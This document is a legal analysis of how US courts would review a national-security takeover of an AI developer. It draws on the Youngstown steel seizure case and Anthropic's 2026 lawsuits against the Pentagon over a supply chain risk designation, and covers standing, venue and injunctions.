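# How US courts would review a national security takeover of an AI developer

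## How a takeover could happen and how a lawsuit begins

The United States government has several legal tools that could put an artificial intelligence (AI) company, or the models it has trained, under government control in the name of national security. A takeover is any government act that transfers control of an AI developer, its models or its computing equipment to the government or to someone it chooses. No administration has carried one out. If one did, the company or its shareholders would probably sue. Their lawyers would first have to establish what legal authority the officials claim, because that authority largely determines which court hears the case, what the company can argue, and how much weight judges give to the government's account of the danger.

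Newspapers usually call a government takeover of an AI developer "nationalization", but according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the term can obscure as much as it clarifies. One reason to use it cautiously is that the government could take a developer's most valuable asset, its model weights, without taking any of its shares. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

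The question became practical in February 2026, in a dispute between the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the military on terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted those limits removed. At a meeting on February 24, he gave the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to agree. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) if the company refused. This 1950 statute lets the president prioritize defence orders, allocate materials and review foreign investment. People familiar with the meeting said in Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to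 Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) that the threat was that the military would use the software whether or not the company agreed.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused two days later. He also pointed out that the government's threats contradicted each other, since officials had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier that endangers the Pentagon's systems, while the DPA threat implied that the country could not do without its product. Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* reported that the president for a time considered an executive order under the DPA as an alternative to blacklisting the company. The government chose the blacklist, and Anthropic sued. It won in a California court in August, though a narrower case was still pending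 in Washington when Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reported the ruling.

Even if Hegseth had gone ahead, the result would have fallen well short of a seizure. Rozenshtein thinks the Pentagon most likely wanted the same model without the contractual limits, so Anthropic would have lost its say over how one very large customer used Claude but kept its staff, buildings and other customers.

### The four routes

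A president in a hurry might issue an order that cites no statute. For example, if intelligence agencies reported an imminent cyberattack, the president might direct the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of a developer's data centres and weights until the danger passed. President Harry Truman issued a closely similar order on April 8, 1952, during the Korean War. A few hours before a national steel strike was due to begin, he ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Truman relied on "the Constitution and laws of the United States" in general and on his position as commander in chief. The order, which FindLaw reproduces, let Sawyer take whatever company property he thought necessary for national defence. The existing managers stayed on and ran the mills for the government.

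The steel companies sued and won, and the decision, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), is still the starting point for any case of this kind. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a president's power to seize private property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself. No statute authorised Truman's seizure, and the Court found no such power in his military command or in the Constitution's general grant of executive power. Justice Robert Jackson added in a concurrence that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

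The ruling still allowed the government to seize steel mills if Congress authorized it. A careful administration would therefore look for a statute first, so the second route, an order under an emergency or defence production statute, is more likely. Officials could, for instance, use the DPA to make a developer accept a contract that puts its best model, including the weights, on government servers. They could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest during a declared emergency.

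The DPA no longer contains the title that let the government requisition property. That title was still in force in 1952, but Truman's lawyers told the Court that its procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let it expire the following year and formally repealed it in 2009, as Press (2026) explains in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes*. The DPA would therefore be less useful today than it was in 1952 to a president who wanted outright possession of a company. The act also expires unless Congress periodically renews it. Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026 that its latest extension would end that September, but in October the administration was still using it to raise fuel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. The company's lawyers would need to check early on whether the act is in force, and which parts of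 it.

The third route is an order over foreign-linked ownership. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign-linked deals under section 721 of the DPA, and the president can block them. For example, if a foreign state fund had bought a minority stake in a developer, CFIUS could reopen the purchase and refuse to clear it unless the developer put government-approved directors in charge of who may access the weights. This would formally be a condition on an investment, but it would shift control of the models. This route is not available against a developer with no foreign investors, because CFIUS would have nothing to review.

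Congress could also pass a short law, perhaps after a serious accident, that names one developer and transfers its models and data centres to the Department of Energy. Such a law would supply the authority that the Supreme Court found missing from Truman's order, because the *Youngstown* majority took it as given that Congress can authorise the taking of private property for public use. But naming one developer would raise a new problem, because the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial.

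The closest thing to such a law in 2026 was a bill that named no company. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The government would get voting shares and equal representation on each board, with the power to block decisions. Sanders mentioned OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when arguing for the tax, but according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, the bill applies to AI businesses with gross receipts above $200 million. The wording matters legally because a tax on a class of large firms is harder to describe as punishment of one of them.

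All four routes involve compulsion, but much of what the government has done with private companies does not. In June 2026, President Trump said the government might take stakes in AI developers in what he called a "partnership" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By November the government held equity in 40 companies, by one count (Klaassen 2026, *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*). Press doubts that the Pentagon's equity deals are lawful, but notes that such deals seldom reach a judge because the company that took the money has little reason to complain and the rules on who may sue keep most other people out. A developer that sold the government a controlling stake under heavy pressure in private might end up in much the same position as one that officials had seized, without any lawsuit.

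### How a case moves through the courts

Most federal cases begin in a district court, where a single judge takes evidence and gives the first ruling. The losing side can appeal to a court of appeals, where three judges usually review that ruling. The side that loses the appeal can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the Court can refuse and usually does.

Some statutes require a company to challenge agency action directly in a court of appeals, by filing a petition for review. Anthropic's dispute involved both this kind of filing and a district court lawsuit. The company sued in a California district court on March 9, 2026. That day, *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) predicted a separate challenge, under a second procurement statute, in the federal appeals court in Washington. A seized developer would have to check which court handles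 challenges under each statute the officials cite, because filing in the wrong one can cause a delay of days that the company cannot spare.

Officials can take control of a company in an evening, but a full lawsuit takes months or years, so the early fighting is over temporary orders. An injunction is a court order that requires a party to do something or stop doing it. The fastest kind is a temporary restraining order (TRO), which lasts days and keeps things as they are until a judge can hear both sides. A preliminary injunction comes next and binds a party until the court decides the case. The government usually responds by seeking a stay, an order that suspends a ruling (or, in other settings, a government action) while a higher court considers it. A stay can remove an injunction's protection the same day the company wins it.

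That is what happened to the steel companies. On April 30, 1952, the district court ordered Sawyer to give up the mills, and the court of appeals stayed the order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard argument on May 12 and ruled on June 2. The ruling was unusually quick for a constitutional case, but it still came almost eight weeks after Truman's order.

Anthropic's case shows how narrow a preliminary injunction can be. The district judge's order of March 26 restored the parties to their position before the government's measures of late February (Lin, 2026). It did not require the Pentagon to buy or use Claude, and it left officials free to take any lawful step that had been open to them before. The judge also stayed the order for seven days, giving the government time to go to a higher court. A company can survive a seven-day stay in a dispute over a blacklist,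 but a stay of that length could decide the matter if officials are waiting to copy a set of model weights.

A suit over the takeover of an AI developer would probably name the official who carried it out rather than the president, just as the steel companies sued Sawyer over Truman's decision. Courts have been very reluctant to issue orders directly to a president since the Supreme Court declined to do so in *Mississippi v. Johnson* in 1867. Companies most often sue federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* in 1992 that the act does not apply to the president.

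The company loses little by this, because someone other than the president has to carry out the order, and an injunction against that person is normally enough to stop it. Anthropic named 18 agencies and 17 officials as defendants, by Lee and colleagues' count. According to PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance* (2026), the resulting injunction barred those agencies and their officers and employees from enforcing a presidential directive, so no court had to issue an order against the president himself.

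### A Friday-evening order

The later sections refer back to this invented case. On a Friday evening, federal officials cite national security and order a US developer to surrender its model weights and control of its data centres. A foreign investor holds 12% of the company's shares.

The scenario includes the 12% stake because it lets officials at least argue that IEEPA and CFIUS apply. Both would be hard to invoke otherwise. Officials might cite several authorities at once, or cite none clearly, as Truman did. The company's lawyers would then have a weekend to prepare for every route except new legislation.

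They would also have to tell the company whether to obey. The steel companies complied under protest and sued. Rozenshtein expects a developer facing a DPA order to do the same, because disobeying one is a crime, and to ask at once for a TRO, which courts can sometimes grant within days. This looks like sound advice for the data centres. The owner's losses may be hard to price, as the *Youngstown* Court thought the steel companies' would be, but officials can run a data centre for two months and then hand it back, as they can a steel mill.

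A seizure of model weights is harder to undo. Once officials have a copy, a judge can order them to delete it, but neither the judge nor the company can reliably confirm that no other copy exists. No court has ruled on a seizure of this kind, so we can only infer how judges would treat that difficulty. The developer's lawyers would try to reach a judge that night, before any transfer began, rather than wait for Monday. In the meantime, they might offer the officials things that a court could later undo, such as supervised access to the buildings and a promise to delete nothing.

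## Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon

The closest real case to a takeover of an AI developer is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which two courts reached opposite results within a month. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. These two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude or enforce them by technical means.

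At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, February 27, 2026, the day after Amodei publicly refused the clause, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, which as written included work unrelated to defence. In the same post, he told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

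The Pentagon did the paperwork afterwards. On Monday, March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo on the risk, and Hegseth made the formal determination on Tuesday. The determination rested on two statutes, as explained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. The older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers from its national security systems. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) and gives agency heads in general a similar power. FASCSA allows challenges only in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, so on March 9 Anthropic filed a petition for review there alongside its California lawsuit.

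Anthropic kept its model weights and computing equipment under these measures, but it stood to lose customers and reputation. It estimated that the measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. Anthropic accepted in both courts that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. The judges were therefore deciding what else the government may do to a supplier it rejects, not whether it may take the supplier's property.

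### The California case

Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. It blocked both social media directives and the designation under section 3252. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask the higher court for an emergency stay, so the injunction remained in force through the summer. On August 27, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. A judge can grant summary judgment, deciding a claim without a trial, when the parties do not genuinely dispute the facts that matter.

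Anthropic claimed that the government had violated its free speech rights by retaliating against it for its public statements. The company had to show that the First Amendment protected those statements, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the statements were a substantial motive for the response. Lin found most of the evidence of motive in the officials' own words. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

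The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin found that the government had not proved this. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. The Pentagon's records showed no supply chain concern before the argument became public. Government lawyers had also said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that the company could not have escaped the measures by signing.

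Courts apply a test that is easier for the government to meet when it acts as an employer or customer and responds to the speech of its own workers or contractors. Lin declined to apply that test because forbidding other companies to deal with Anthropic went well beyond ending a contract. She considered this an exercise of sovereign power, and added that Anthropic would have won under the easier test too. By the same reasoning, an order to surrender model weights would be an exercise of sovereign power, although no court has ruled on this.

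Lin held that due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to reply before the government acted. The company had a protected interest because officials had both damaged its reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. A reply might also have changed the outcome. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the model is running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. Officials showed no emergency that justified skipping notice and a reply, and they could not easily cite secrecy because they had filed the entire administrative record on the public docket.

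The APA claims were in some ways the easiest. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. The designation relied on section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system. Lin read this as covering hidden acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The statute also requires the secretary to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth repeated the statutory phrase, but Lin found nothing in the record to show that anyone had considered a milder step. An obvious one was to remove Claude through ordinary procurement rules, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

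Lin also found that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext. The ruling relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected an agency's contrived explanation for its decision. Hegseth had ordered the designation on a Friday, and the supporting analysis was dated the following Monday. On March 17, Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic might well shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in future updates. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials were discussing joint work on Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

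Few plaintiffs have such strong evidence of pretext. Officials who planned a takeover with legal advice would probably write their justification before acting and avoid posting their opinion of the company on social media, which would make pretext much harder for a seized developer to prove.

#### The claim Anthropic lost

Anthropic also argued that the president had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. This ultra vires claim (a claim that an official acted without legal authority) relied on *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case. Lin rejected it. Anthropic had cited four procurement statutes in passing without claiming that the president had violated any of them. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a complaint that the president exceeded a statute is not by itself a constitutional claim. Anthropic also had to show that he had clearly exceeded any constitutional authority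 of his own, and its brief reference to Congress's power over spending was not enough.

The loss made little practical difference, because Lin relied on other grounds to block the agencies from carrying out the directive. It is probably a weak guide to how a court would treat a seizure order that cited no statute, which a developer would challenge mainly under *Youngstown*. Presidents have a more plausible claim to control which software federal agencies use than Truman had to run private steel mills. The more useful lesson is that a developer's lawyers should identify the statutes that the order violates and plead them separately from the constitutional claim.

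#### Why Lin cancelled the designation

The government asked Lin to send the matter back to the Pentagon for a better explanation if she found an APA violation, and to leave the designation in force meanwhile. Courts sometimes do this, depending on how serious the agency's errors are and how much disruption cancellation would cause. Lin noted that the D.C. Circuit had left national security designations in place where the only errors were procedural, but here the Pentagon had also misapplied the substance of section 3252. Officials also could not point to any harm from the preliminary injunction, which they had obeyed for five months. She therefore cancelled, or vacated, the designation. She added a permanent injunction because vacating the Pentagon's action would not stop other agencies from following the president's post. She refused the government's request to suspend that injunction for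 seven days, though she had granted such a pause in March.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, where this argument was much more successful.

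### The D.C. Circuit case

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on March 11 to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case went on. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on April 8. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints their order at length. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*) against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during an active military conflict.

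The judges did not decide the merits when they refused the stay. They called the legal questions novel and difficult and put the case on a fast schedule. They also asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The law firm Jones Walker noted that this was the factual point Lin had relied on in March. The government had also argued that FASCSA gave the court no power to grant a stay. The panel avoided that question, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*.

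A developer facing seizure could contest the April comparison. Anthropic mainly lost revenue, but if officials were about to copy a company's weights, money could not readily repair the loss. The company would also be asking judges to stop a seizure, which would not require them to supervise procurement. However, the government would also have a stronger argument if it said it needed the model itself for a war already under way.

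#### The majority's reasoning

The D.C. Circuit panel ruled for the government, two to one, on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Rao. Even on the fast schedule, the decision came more than six months after Anthropic filed.

Katsas starts with FASCSA's definition of supply chain risk, which includes the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" the design or operation of a product so as to "deny" its function. He gave these words their dictionary meanings, to control skilfully and to refuse, neither of which requires a bad motive. He was willing to assume that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but he held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

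The facts then fit the definition fairly easily. Anthropic acknowledges that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and government users had encountered these refusals more than once. There had also been a disagreement over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The majority said this had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. This reasoning makes practical sense, because a commander whose software refuses an order has the same problem whether the supplier acted from malice or on principle.

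Anthropic answered that it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to use AI systems "trapped in amber". He also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break rather than take milder measures, which would have required a slow and expensive review of every possible use of Claude by every major contractor.

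FASCSA normally requires notice to the supplier before an exclusion, but an agency head can postpone it for an urgent national security reason. Anthropic said there had been no such urgency. The majority held that any mistake on this point was harmless because Anthropic could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The Pentagon had sent its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to change his mind. The constitutional due process claim also failed, because the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic after the exclusion instead of before it.

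The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but it found no causal link between that advocacy and the exclusion. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, and the Pentagon could have responded the same way to a company that had said nothing in public.

#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson disagreed about what "manipulate" means. Because the word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering only subversive acts carried out by deception. She found support in the legislative history, which she said was about "nefarious actors". On her reading, FASCSA did not cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked.

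She also argued that, under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation, as CCIA quotes her. Whichever company replaced Anthropic would then have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words described a narrower threat.

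This seems the better reading of the list, since Congress would have had little reason to specify malice in one item if the last item covered any skilful control. But according to CCIA, Henderson's dissent addressed only the definition, so a seized developer could not cite it on free speech or notice.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Much of the disagreement between the two rulings comes from the statutes' different wording. Section 3252 requires an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, while FASCSA requires only a person who may "manipulate" a product. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252's narrower definition, so both rulings could be correct on that point. An administration planning its next action would choose FASCSA, the broader statute.

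On speech and notice, both courts applied the same Constitution to largely the same events, so the wording cannot explain why they split. They split partly because they were reviewing different acts. Lin was reviewing the president's post and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. The ban reached far beyond the Pentagon's own systems, and government lawyers did not try to justify it. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under FASCSA. An order telling thousands of other companies to avoid Anthropic looks more like punishment than a decision to stop using its product.

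The two courts also used different records and legal standards. Lin considered evidence from outside the Pentagon's file, including Michael's "very close" email, and required the government to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. She would excuse a procedural error only if it clearly had no effect on the decision. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled, the Pentagon had heard and rejected Anthropic's objections, and the majority expected the company to show that the delay had hurt it. Katsas also said that national security assessments call for "more deference", meaning that judges should give more weight to the government's own judgment. Lin accepted that she owed deference, but found that she had nothing to defer to, because there was no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage.

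Both judges accepted that Anthropic influences Claude by training new versions, but they drew opposite conclusions from this. Lin thought it posed no urgent danger, because the Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it. Katsas thought the Pentagon would keep depending on Anthropic's choices for as long as it wanted a current model. A court reviewing a takeover might face the same disagreement, since officials could cite this dependence as a reason to take the weights and train the model themselves.

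Who the judges were may also have mattered. President Biden appointed Lin, and President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. But Henderson, who dissented, was also appointed by a Republican, George H. W. Bush. A seized developer could not choose its panel, and in a case under a statute like FASCSA it could not choose its court either.

### Where the cases stand

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Lin's decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not acted on the request by November 20, when Samuel Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full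 court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. These cases show that the full court is willing to overrule a panel of this kind, but the odds are hard to estimate without knowing how many requests it turned down.

In the California case, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It ruled in September, but by then Lin's final judgment had superseded the injunction. It is unclear whether the government has appealed that judgment. For now, Anthropic is free of the designation under section 3252 but still subject to the one under FASCSA, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

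## Who can sue, and in which court

A company's board of directors normally decides whether the company sues. In the Friday-evening example, if officials demanded the weights but left the directors in office, the board could meet by phone that night and instruct lawyers. The company would also have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. Losing its weights and control of its data centres would clearly be a concrete injury.

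The case is harder if officials also replace the directors, because the new board would control the company's lawyers and could decline to sue or drop a suit the old board had just filed.

### If the government replaces the board

The dismissed directors could argue that their removal was unlawful and that they still speak for the company. A similar dispute began in March 2025, when the Trump administration removed most of the board of the United States Institute of Peace, a nonprofit corporation, and took over its headquarters. Former directors sued in their own names and the institute's. A district judge ruled for them in May, but the D.C. Circuit stayed the ruling in June. Congress created the institute by statute, so its case is only a rough guide to what would happen at a private company. Still, a judge could hardly refuse to hear the former directors without first deciding whether the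 order removing them was lawful, which is the main question in the case.

Shareholders might also sue. The leading case on their rights comes from the 2008 rescue of the insurer American International Group (AIG). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent AIG $85 billion, and the government took 79.9% of its equity. Starr International, an AIG shareholder, sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States. The judge found that the Federal Reserve Act did not allow the government to take the equity, but he awarded Starr nothing because AIG's shares would have been worthless without the loan.

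In *Starr International Company v. US* (2017), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, held that Starr had no standing to bring this claim. The judges applied the law of Delaware, where AIG is incorporated. Under that law, a claim belongs to the company if the company suffered the harm and would receive the remedy, and a shareholder can pursue it only on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. AIG had issued new shares to the government, which reduced the value and voting power of every existing share equally. Starr said this was no different from seizing four out of every five shares. The judges disagreed, because the government had not taken existing shares from anyone. The Department of Justice defended the standing ruling in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's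 *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

An AI developer's shareholders would face the same problem in most takeovers. An order to surrender model weights injures the company, and shareholders lose money only because the company has. Under a law like Senator Sanders's stock tax, the claim would probably also belong to the company if the company paid the tax in new shares. Shareholders would have a much better direct claim if officials took their existing shares. A government that wanted fewer lawsuits would therefore have a reason to take assets or new shares instead.

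Starr could sue directly over a later event, AIG's merger of every 20 common shares into one, which Starr alleged the government had engineered to avoid a shareholder vote. By then the government was AIG's controlling shareholder, and it did not dispute that minority shareholders could sue over harm it had done to them in that role. Starr lost on the facts. Shareholders could try a similar argument after a takeover, but it would now have less legal support, because in *Brookfield Asset Management v. Rosson* (2021) Delaware's highest court overruled the decision that had let minority shareholders sue directly when a controlling shareholder diluted their stake.

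The remaining option is a derivative suit, but a shareholder of a Delaware company must normally ask the directors to sue first, and can go ahead only if they wrongly refuse or could not consider the request impartially. AIG's directors declined to sue, and the Federal Circuit treated this as a business judgment that was theirs to make. A court would have less reason to defer to directors whom the government had just installed, since they would be deciding whether to sue the people who appointed them. The Federal Circuit accepted similar reasoning in *First Hartford v. United States* (1999), when it let a failed bank's shareholder sue on the bank's behalf because the federal receiver running the bank had a conflict of interest. But the government would contest the point, and arguing about it could take months, so a derivative suit is a poor way to stop officials from copying weights over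 a weekend.

Shareholders have more freedom to bring some constitutional claims. In 2008, the new Federal Housing Finance Agency became conservator (a manager with legal power to run a troubled company) of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Recovery Act, which created the agency, gave it the shareholders' rights "with respect to" the companies. Four years later, the agency agreed that the companies would pay the Treasury nearly their entire net worth every quarter. Shareholders argued that this exceeded the agency's powers, and that the agency was unconstitutional because the president could not freely dismiss its director.

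In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected the shareholders' statutory claim but let their constitutional claim proceed. They had lost money, and the conservator had not acquired their right to a constitutionally structured agency, because everyone in the country shares that right. By the same reasoning, a developer's shareholders could probably argue that the president had no constitutional power to order a takeover, even if the government controlled the board. They would have more trouble claiming compensation for the weights, because the Federal Circuit held in *Fairholme Funds v. United States* (2022) that shareholders' compensation claims over the same quarterly payments belonged to the companies.

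### Developers under a trust or a foundation

Some AI developers have another body above the board. At Anthropic, a group of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the directors. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business. Neither body could simply sue in the company's name, because Delaware law leaves the management of a company, including its lawsuits, to the directors.

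The trustees' main power is to choose those directors. If officials dismissed Anthropic's board, the trustees could try to elect a new one, which could then authorise the suit. To prevent this, the government would have to argue that its order had also suspended the trustees' powers. The trustees could then sue over the loss of their right to elect directors. This would probably be a direct claim, because the right belongs to them and not to the company. A foundation that owned shares could also bring a derivative suit.

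Large investors might hesitate to sue the government if it is also their customer. Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026) discloses two shareholders with at least 10% of the company's stock, Google and Amazon Web Services, and both sell cloud computing to the government.

### District court or the D.C. Circuit

Most claims against a takeover belong in a federal district court. A company can sue federal officials where they work or where the main events took place. It can also sue where it has its headquarters, unless the case involves land or buildings. A California developer suing over a data centre in Texas may therefore be unable to rely on its headquarters alone, but it could point to events in California, such as the government's demand for its model weights.

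Congress can replace these rules with an exclusive-review clause, which sends all challenges to one named court. Section 721, the foreign investment statute, has such a clause, as does FASCSA, the procurement law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. FASCSA's clause, 41 U.S.C. 1327 (printed in full in govinfo's *Title 41*), bars any challenge, in any federal court or agency, to a FASCSA exclusion or to the steps an agency takes to carry one out, except a petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice. That court can cancel the exclusion on roughly the same grounds as under the APA, including a violation of the Constitution. Its decision is the company's only judicial remedy, apart from review by the Supreme Court.

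The clause applies to "covered procurement actions", which according to the D.C. Circuit include barring an agency from contracting with a supplier and barring contractors from using that supplier for agency work. Seizing a supplier's property is a different kind of act. If officials announced a FASCSA exclusion on the same evening as a seizure, they might argue that the seizure helped carry out the exclusion and that only the D.C. Circuit could review it. The company would answer that FASCSA lets agencies refuse a product but not seize it.

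Section 1327 does not cover the Pentagon's other designation, made under section 3252, so Anthropic had to argue retaliation and lack of due process in two courts. It won first in California, but according to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit held that the August ruling did not control its own review, because FASCSA is broader than section 3252 and Congress had assigned FASCSA cases to the D.C. Circuit alone.

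Even the D.C. Circuit, the right court, was not certain that it could hear the case. In the April order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges told both sides to address whether the Pentagon had taken any covered procurement action yet. If the Pentagon had only announced that it might, Anthropic could have been too early for the D.C. Circuit and barred by section 1327 from every other court. The judges went on to decide the merits. By then Anthropic had filed a second petition, probably over Hegseth's refusal in June to reconsider, and the court had joined it to the first that month. A seized developer should likewise file again after each new decision, in case its first petition was premature.

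### When a review clause covers constitutional claims

Section 1327 expressly includes constitutional claims, but many review clauses do not mention them, so courts have to decide whether Congress meant the special procedure to cover them. The usual test comes from *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), in which a mining company asked a district court to stop safety officials from enforcing a rule. The statute sent such disputes to a commission and then to a court of appeals, and the Supreme Court held that the company had to follow that procedure. The Court considered whether keeping the company out of district court would deny it any meaningful review, whether its claim was separate from the disputes the procedure was meant to handle, and whether the claim was outside the agency's expertise.

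In *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), the Court applied the same test and let Axon, which makes Tasers, go straight to a district court. Axon argued that the Federal Trade Commission's in-house judges had more protection from dismissal than the Constitution allows. The injury it claimed was having to go through an illegitimate proceeding, which an appeals court could not undo afterwards. The Court added that the ordinary expense and disruption of an agency case would not be enough to let a company bypass the agency process.

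A developer could not rely on *Axon* merely because it thought a takeover unconstitutional, since it would be objecting to the result of the government's decision and not to a hearing. Its better argument is that the special procedure cannot protect it in time. The government argued against Anthropic that the appeals court had no power to suspend the order. If that argument succeeded in a takeover case, the developer could tell a district judge that a petition to the appeals court is not meaningful review, because it cannot stop the copying. No court has ruled on the developer's argument, but it seems reasonable under *Thunder Basin*.

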